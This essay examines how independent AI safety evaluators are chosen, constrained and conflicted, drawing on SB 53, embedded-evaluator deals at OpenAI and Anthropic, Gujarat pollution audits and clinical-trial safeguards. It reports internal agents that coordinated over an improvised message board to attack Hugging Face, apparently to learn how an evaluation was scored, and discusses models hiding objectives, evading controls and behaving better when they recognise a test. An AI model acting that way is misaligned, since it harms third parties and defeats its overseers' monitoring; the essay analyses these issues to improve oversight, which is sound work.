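California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents a way around an unresponsive manager. Developers may not punish them for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, send them monthly updates and inform directors and officers every quarter.

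These protections have large gaps. An engineer who finds a problem during ordinary work may not qualify, because assessing risk isn't her job. This part of the law also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not protect the kind of communication at issue in Korbak's dismissal, though other employment laws might. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester's unease about GPT-4o's manner would have fallen far short of that threshold.

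SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include cases where a model raises the risk of a catastrophe by deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days. It has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law.

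A bad test result is usually not an incident under either law. OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra without filing an incident report, but SB 53 would still have required it to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and follow its own published safety framework.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Not For Private Gain considers the new document much weaker. Under the old one, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate its models, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The old one covers models that only employees use, while the new one is largely limited to models released to the public. California can fine OpenAI for breaking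 the promises in the new document, but the stricter promises in the old one remain voluntary.

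## Are outside testers less biased than staff?

Outside testers don't answer to the developer's managers, and few of them own its shares. But they need the developer's permission to test its unreleased systems, and the developer usually sets the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts the company used at the time. Testers had to submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval, and everything an unreleased model produced counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

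A tester who found something alarming in an unreleased model needed OpenAI's permission to publish the finding. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5. But readers couldn't tell what it had refused, or what testers had left out because they expected a refusal.

### Why testing the finished model was not enough

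Until 2026, outside testers mostly tested a model shortly before its release, through an interface much like the one customers use. They could learn what the model was able to do, but very little about how the developer used and supervised it internally.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a cybersecurity evaluation inside OpenAI. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack depended on an insecure sandbox, monitoring that didn't stop the agents, and staff who misread the warning signs. A test of the finished model would not have examined any of these.

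Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument. Apollo tests models for scheming and was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the post, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The order of events still supports that conclusion. An embedded tester might also have misread the signs, but she would have had less reason to want the evaluation to continue.

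Outsiders who arrive after an incident may not get everything they need. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

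Earlier in the year, METR tried a broader review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and they could withdraw partway through. If companies withdraw when their results look bad, the public report will cover only those that stayed, much as journals once published mostly the successful antidepressant trials.

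### What the companies promised and what they granted

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

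Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the model's reputation.

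A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a narrower job than Altman's pledge suggested.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

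METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a separate test of the monitors.

Goodfire studies how AI models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but concludes that the programme as a whole doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

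Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four partners, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

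Access to staff is especially limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

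This rule could do a lot of harm, because the employee with the most worrying information may be the one who least wants the company to know she is talking. Such an employee could reasonably be cautious after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been METR's contact. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The relationships may deepen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. For now, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer than OpenAI's arrangements to what both chief executives promised.

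### Who can redact and who can veto

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report on METR's behalf. The terms at the time let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, a power it gave up in October. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

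As METR describes the newer terms, Anthropic can redact non-public information but has no veto. METR can disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether a finding depends heavily on the redacted material. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic extensively redacted the evidence, saying it did so to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

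Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR's right to describe the gaps makes it harder for the company to hide a bad result. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself rather than METR, argues that this is a serious problem because the science is so immature. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures mean, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and if only one of them can see it, nobody will discover that the other would have disagreed.

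OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes staff's doubts hard to report. Some testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, for example, and a feeling like that is difficult to establish independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

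The most restrictive term I know of in these agreements would be easy to overlook.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal models, so if Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar internal model, it could not tell the public. It will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them, but outsiders couldn't check whether the committee did.

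Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a published reply from the developer saying which recommendations it will adopt. The agreements at both companies meet some of these conditions, but the ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with them.

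### The conflicts that remain

Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to invite it back. Transluce will finish its six weeks in January and write its report at about the time it settles the details of a larger assessment with OpenAI. A harsh report could make that negotiation harder. Transluce's staff know they can't do the work without OpenAI's agreement, so this risk can matter even if OpenAI never threatens anyone.

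Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei's comparison with banking is weak on this point, since a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own none of its equity and to be financially and operationally independent of it, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

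Gyges also doubts that METR's outlook is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Forensic experts in Murrie's experiment shifted their scores after 15 minutes with a lawyer, and METR's team will spend far longer with Anthropic's staff.

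Shared beliefs could make an evaluator either stricter or more lenient. People who join METR tend to take catastrophic risks seriously, which should make them alert to danger. But if they also think Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, they may be reluctant to damage it. Hiring evaluators from several organisations won't correct this bias if they all come from the same circle.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as an evaluator also working for the developer or a direct competitor. Transluce will use the standard to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

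Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many loopholes. Its employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation, so it misses a job that someone left a month earlier, a finished consulting contract or a pending offer. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous four years. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't show this.

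AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is also unusual, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own.

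Donors can also create a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members have ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations, and that AEF-1 doesn't require donors to reveal their stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could take no money from a developer and still depend on a donor who owns shares in it.

Most of these criticisms are fair, and the checklist could easily be fixed by making it cover several years and adding a question about job offers. But AEF-1's general rule on conflicts could already cover a pending offer, even though the checklist has no question about one. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. He calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but none of his examples shows that a conflict changed a finding. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic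 about the early warning threshold two weeks before the company's shares began trading, which is some evidence against capture. One disagreement can't show that METR is unbiased, but an evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would probably have avoided it.

The evaluators' only known reply to Bak-Coleman came after his first post, when people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He made AEF-1 the subject of his second post, published on 3 December. The forum doesn't seem to have answered that post.

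### Disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, which can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students acting as estimators guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure.

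When advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more if the estimator guessed high, they suggested about $20, and when the estimator also knew about this incentive, they suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses still went up. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

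Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Professional evaluators with reputations to protect may behave better than students who will never meet again. But readers who learn that one member of an AI evaluation team was discussing a job with the developer, like the estimators in the study, have no idea how much to adjust the result.

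Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (*Nothing to Declare*, 2014), advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Evaluators can more easily turn down a job offer, or leave the team while considering one, than find a host that doesn't control access.

US accounting rules go further than disclosure. A firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, but to protect the developer's trade secrets. A rule for that purpose would keep an evaluator from joining a competitor, whereas a rule to protect the findings would have to keep her from joining the company she has just assessed.

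### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside testers more truthful comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as AI developers choose their testers. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

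The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technical staff returned to some of the factories without warning the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept the old system.

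Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors caught only about 12% of the violators. The same arithmetic as for a clean AI test shows that about 56% of the factories with a clean report were breaking the limit. That is close to the 59% rate among all factories, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report.

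The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one, where the factory didn't choose or pay them. Dishonest auditors therefore can't fully explain the old system's bias.

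The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than most factories had been paying, and a better-paid auditor can afford to do the measurements properly. Pollution measurements are also easier to check than AI evaluations that depend on judgement, because a second person can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. A second AI evaluation team could still reread the same transcripts or repeat the same attacks.

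Random re-checks can catch repeated falsification even when they are rare. If someone re-checks one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The same would apply to an evaluator who softened ten findings, if the team re-checking them had the same access.

Assigning AI evaluators at random would be harder, because only a few organisations can do the work and each needs weeks to learn a company's systems. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to be continuous, which conflicts with changing the evaluator often. One compromise would be to keep a resident team, such as METR's at Anthropic, and have somebody other than the developer pick a second organisation at random to re-check part of the team's work.

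### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the tester

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". A legally required audit is an improvement on one by invitation, since the developer can't cancel it when the news is bad. But "retain" means the developer hires the auditor, and presumably pays it and can replace it the following year. This is close to the old system in Gujarat. The auditor also checks whether the developer complies with the law, for example by publishing a safety framework, so a favourable audit won't necessarily mean the models are safe.

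The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The company appoints these evaluators itself. It can skip external testing if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched in good time and found nobody qualified.

A developer can bias the results just by choosing who tests its model, even if every tester is honest. If five testers each estimated the model's risk with some random error, the lowest estimate would be about 1.2 standard deviations below the truth on average. A developer can't see the estimates before it hires someone, but after a few years it will know which testers tend to be lenient.

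Several American laws and bills would give a government some say over who can test AI systems, through "independent verification organisations". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) survey these laws and bills in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. California's SB 813, passed in September, lets a state agency approve organisations that demonstrate expertise and independence, but doesn't require developers to use one. Connecticut has a pilot programme in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own standards. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce.

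A licence lets the government remove a tester that does bad work, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreements allow. Licensing doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed tester, or a tester from worrying about next year's contract. To prevent both problems, someone other than the developer would have to assign the tester and handle its payment. Kalkar and colleagues discuss funds that separate those who pay from those who evaluate, as the common pool did in Gujarat. Developers could still bear the cost, for example through a levy based on their revenue.

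Governments fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, so a developer can't cut off their money. But it can decline to invite them to test its systems, and a government that wants AI investment may be reluctant to quarrel with developers.

Without waiting for a law, companies could make a smaller change by letting a board committee hire and dismiss their outside testers. In a US listed company, the board's audit committee has this power over the accountants, and the managers whose figures they check do not. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have the same power over the company's embedded assessors. The committee already receives Transluce's unredacted findings and hears disputes over access, but the company chose the four organisations and decides what each may see.

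## Which safeguards from clinical trials can be built into a company's own tests?

Drug companies run most of the trials of their own products. Regulators can still use the results, partly because rules limit what the people running a trial know and what they can change. An AI company could adopt similar rules without waiting for a law or an outside evaluator. These rules don't eliminate bias. Cochrane's reviewers found that sponsored trials had satisfactory blinding more often than other trials but still favoured the sponsor.

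### Taking the name off

In trials where blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, those who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its benefit, though comparisons between separate trials found that blinding had little effect. For an AI company, stored transcripts are the easiest thing to blind. Someone outside the testing team replaces the models' names with codes, mixes the new model's transcripts with its predecessor's and a competitor's, and keeps the key. The graders don't know which model is waiting for release, and they also shouldn't know what result the company hopes for or how close the count of failures is to a threshold. A grader who knows that one more case of deception would block a launch may look harder for an innocent explanation.

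Graders who aren't told which model they are reading can still recognise it by the phrases it often uses or the way it lays out an answer. Rewriting the transcripts to disguise these habits could destroy evidence of deception. But the company can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which model produced each transcript. If 100 transcripts come equally from two models, a grader who guesses at random has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right.

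Blinding can also help test a vague impression. When some OpenAI testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, the company could have given ten testers the old and new versions without labels and asked which seemed stranger. If the versions were equally strange, nine or more of the ten would pick the new one only about 1% of the time. The comparison takes a day or two, so developers could repeat it for every update.

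Blinding testers works best when the versions are similar. Testers will recognize a much more capable model, much as patients recognize a drug with strong side effects, and they need to work with a model for weeks to judge whether it could replace a researcher. In such cases the company can still blind the people who process the answers. In the survey on Opus 4.6, staff who knew which answer would clear the model decided which replies to query. An analyst who didn't know could have queried a random sample of all 16 replies.

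### When the grader is the company's own model

Developers now use AI models, often their own, for much of the grading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, and recent experiments suggest that removing the label only partly solves the problem.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model favoured its own answers, even models whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the others ranked it (interval 1.18 to 1.26). Neither the quality of the answers, nor their order, nor being told who wrote them explained the preference.

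Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result by removing style as well as names. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so the judges had no writing to recognise. They no longer favoured their own selections when these were unlabelled. When labels were added, they scored anything labelled as their own higher and anything labelled as another model's lower, regardless of which model had made the selection.

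The two results are compatible if both labels and content can trigger the bias. A medical answer without a name still contains its author's style and factual assumptions. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will recommend it when answering and approve that recommendation when grading, even if the model doesn't favor its own answers. In a safety test, this would be as harmful as favoritism, because the grader would miss the errors it is prone to make.

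Giving AI judges written criteria doesn't stop them from favouring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 judges that marked answers against a list of requirements. On programming tasks, self-preference reached 1.88 for answers that a judge recognised as its own, on a measure where 1 means no self-preference. The bias also grew with the length of the answer on programming and health tasks, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. The transcripts that matter most for safety record agents working for hours, so they are very long.

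An older model from the same company may not be neutral either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the judge favored the related model's answers. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would show this preference about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

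Most of these experiments measured how good an answer was, not whether a model had deceived anyone, so the bias could be larger or smaller in safety tests. Models tend to rate a risky action as safer when asked about it in the conversation where they took it, so a grader should at least start from a fresh conversation. Using another developer's model as a second grader would help more. A company that doesn't want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor could run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers, although that model may be a less skilled grader.

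Unlike doctors, AI graders can judge the same case twice without remembering it. A company can have its grader score the same 1,000 transcripts twice, labelled first as its own model's and then as a competitor's. Any consistent difference in the scores is bias from the label. The company can repeat the test whenever it changes the grader, and publish the result next to the grader's scores.

### Models that recognise a test

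Drug trials also blind the patients. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, found 12 trials that had randomly split patients into blinded and unblinded groups. Patients who knew their treatment reported a benefit 0.56 standard deviations larger than blinded patients did. Most of the trials tested acupuncture, where expectations may matter more than usual.

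In an AI test, the model is in the patient's position, and it may behave better if it recognises the test. Hospital staff also behave better when they know they are being watched. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) reports that staff at a Canadian hospital cleaned their hands about three times as often when an auditor was in sight, as measured by electronic sensors.

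The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model made more frequent references to being tested than two earlier Claude models did. Such counts miss any model that detects a test without mentioning it. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that evaluators have to work out how a model that detects it is being watched would behave outside the test.

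Researchers can try to blind a model to a test by suppressing internal signals that seem to represent being tested, which no doctor can do with a patient. When Anthropic's researchers did this for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The blinding is imperfect because suppressing a signal may disturb other things and the model may still detect the test in other ways.

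Anthropic argues in its August risk report that models' awareness of tests only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this awareness undermines the assessments far more if the model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has the most to gain from behaving well when watched. Suppose testers catch 90% of ordinary flaws but only 30% of flaws that a model hides whenever it suspects a test. If each kind of flaw has a 20% chance of being present before testing, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance of an ordinary flaw to 2.4%, but the chance of a hidden one only to about 15%. Averaging over both kinds of flaw would conceal this difference.

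Companies can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from employees' real tasks. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in daily use, as the hospital compared hand-washing with and without an auditor. But unlike patients, who don't usually learn from earlier trials, a model may have been trained on descriptions of published tests, so a later model may recognise a test that an earlier one didn't.

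### Planting flaws on purpose

A company can estimate how many flaws its testers miss by hiding some known ones and counting how many they find. Medical researchers have tested their own experts this way. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of the papers they sent to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper, and training improved this only slightly.

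The best-known AI exercise of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's researchers trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automatic scorer that guides training, even when the scoring criteria were odd. For example, the scorer supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

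Four teams that didn't know the objective had up to three days to find it. Three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference. Three out of four is also too imprecise to be much use as an estimate of sensitivity, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

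A useful estimate needs many flaws. Suppose a company plants 20 and its testers find 12. Their estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. If there was a 20% chance of a serious flaw before testing, the chance after a clean report is

0.2 × (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 9%

At the ends of the interval, the answer is about 14% or 5%. If testers found 60 of 100 planted flaws, the range would narrow to between 7% and 11%. System cards usually don't include even the rough figure from 20 flaws, and readers can't tell from a clean report alone whether 14% or 5% is closer to the truth.

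These figures assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, but planted flaws may well be easier to find. Testers will tend to think of the same kinds of flaws as the colleagues who plant them. Planting also leaves traces. The training data for the model with the hidden objective included documents describing the scorer's preferences, and searching them helped the successful teams. A natural flaw comes with no such description. If testers who find 60% of planted flaws would find only 30% of natural ones, a clean report leaves a 15% chance of a flaw instead of 9%.

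The error can also go the other way, because researchers may train a model to hide a planted flaw so well that it is harder to find than any natural one. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, found that an AI investigator's success varied greatly with the training methods used to plant and conceal them. A company should therefore use several of these methods and report the results for each.

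People also search better when they know there is something to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. An AI company that holds a special exercise, as Anthropic did, is testing its staff under conditions more like the second session. To estimate how well they find flaws in routine work, it would have to plant flaws rarely and without warning.

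The cancers in that study were real ones from earlier patients, and AI companies could likewise reuse real flaws from earlier models. They could give testers an unlabelled copy of a model with a problem that nobody noticed until after release, provided the testers hadn't heard about it. It would be even easier to slip a few known cases of deception into each grader's pile of transcripts and count how many the grader catches. Companies could also stage incidents to measure how often employees report what they see.

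Anthropic has tried a related check with naturally occurring flaws. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was for the in-house findings to be more substantial in total, which doesn't measure sensitivity. A system could find 50 jailbreaks and still miss every one that the bounty hunters found. The share of the bounty hunters' jailbreaks that the system also found would be more informative.

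### Writing the plan down first

Registration requires researchers to publish their plan before the trial. This is meant to stop them from choosing the outcome, the cut-off or the group of patients after seeing the data.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when registration had become standard.

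Registration may not have caused the drop. By 2000, doctors may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Patients in the control groups were also getting better ordinary care, which left less room for a new drug to help, and standards for reporting trials had improved. Since only the later trials were registered, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

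Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome, which favours registration as the explanation. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000. That freedom was therefore enough to produce the difference, though this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers chose their main outcomes that way.

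Registration works only if someone compares the report with the plan. In the *COMPare* project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter to the journal. The trial teams had added 357 outcomes without disclosing that these weren't in their plans.

An AI company could register a plan for its formal evaluations before testing a new model. The plan would specify the scaffold, the number of attempts, when staff may rerun a test and how they will treat missing answers. In the survey on Opus 4.6, such a plan would have kept Anthropic from counting a missing answer as a no. The company could also record the score it expects, which would show over time whether its staff are too optimistic.

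When publishing a plan would reveal dangerous details or trade secrets, the company could publish only the plan's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. An auditor who was later shown the plan could recalculate the code to check whether the text had changed. One plan could cover many versions of a model, so weekly updates are not a major obstacle.

Registration works less well for red-teaming. A drug trial is designed to answer a question chosen in advance, while a red-teamer is supposed to follow whatever looks suspicious. A company could still register how many hours the team will spend and what will count as a serious flaw, without telling anyone where to look. That would make it harder to end the search early if the first results were reassuring.

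### When the threshold itself changes

A threshold is a kind of registration, because the company announces what it will treat as dangerous before it has a model that dangerous. But companies can revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, the same month it made its tenuous case for Opus 4.6. The current version has no threshold for entry-level work.

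In the current version, the cost of replacing the research staff is competitive if it is no more than about five times what the staff cost. A doubled pace of AI progress also meets the threshold, but only if AI is plausibly responsible for a large part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better methods normally improve models by a factor of nine in a year, a doubled pace would mean a factor of 81, or two years' progress in one.

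Anthropic changed this definition in April and again on 8 July 2026, and its August risk report lists the update. The July revision covers cases where AI offsets a slowdown. Progress now has to be twice as fast as it would be without AI, and also twice as fast as it was in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. Suppose progress once ran at 10 points a year, would have slowed to 6 by now without AI, and runs at 14 with it. The model doesn't cross the threshold, because 14 is more than twice 6 but less than twice 10.

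These changes could reflect honest learning. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace isn't a sign of that, even if AI is keeping it steady. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define. The policy also gained a separate category for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, which is likely to apply first to models that AI companies use heavily themselves. METR and Cotra already doubt that Anthropic is still below the threshold, which suggests that the company wasn't trying to set one it would never reach.

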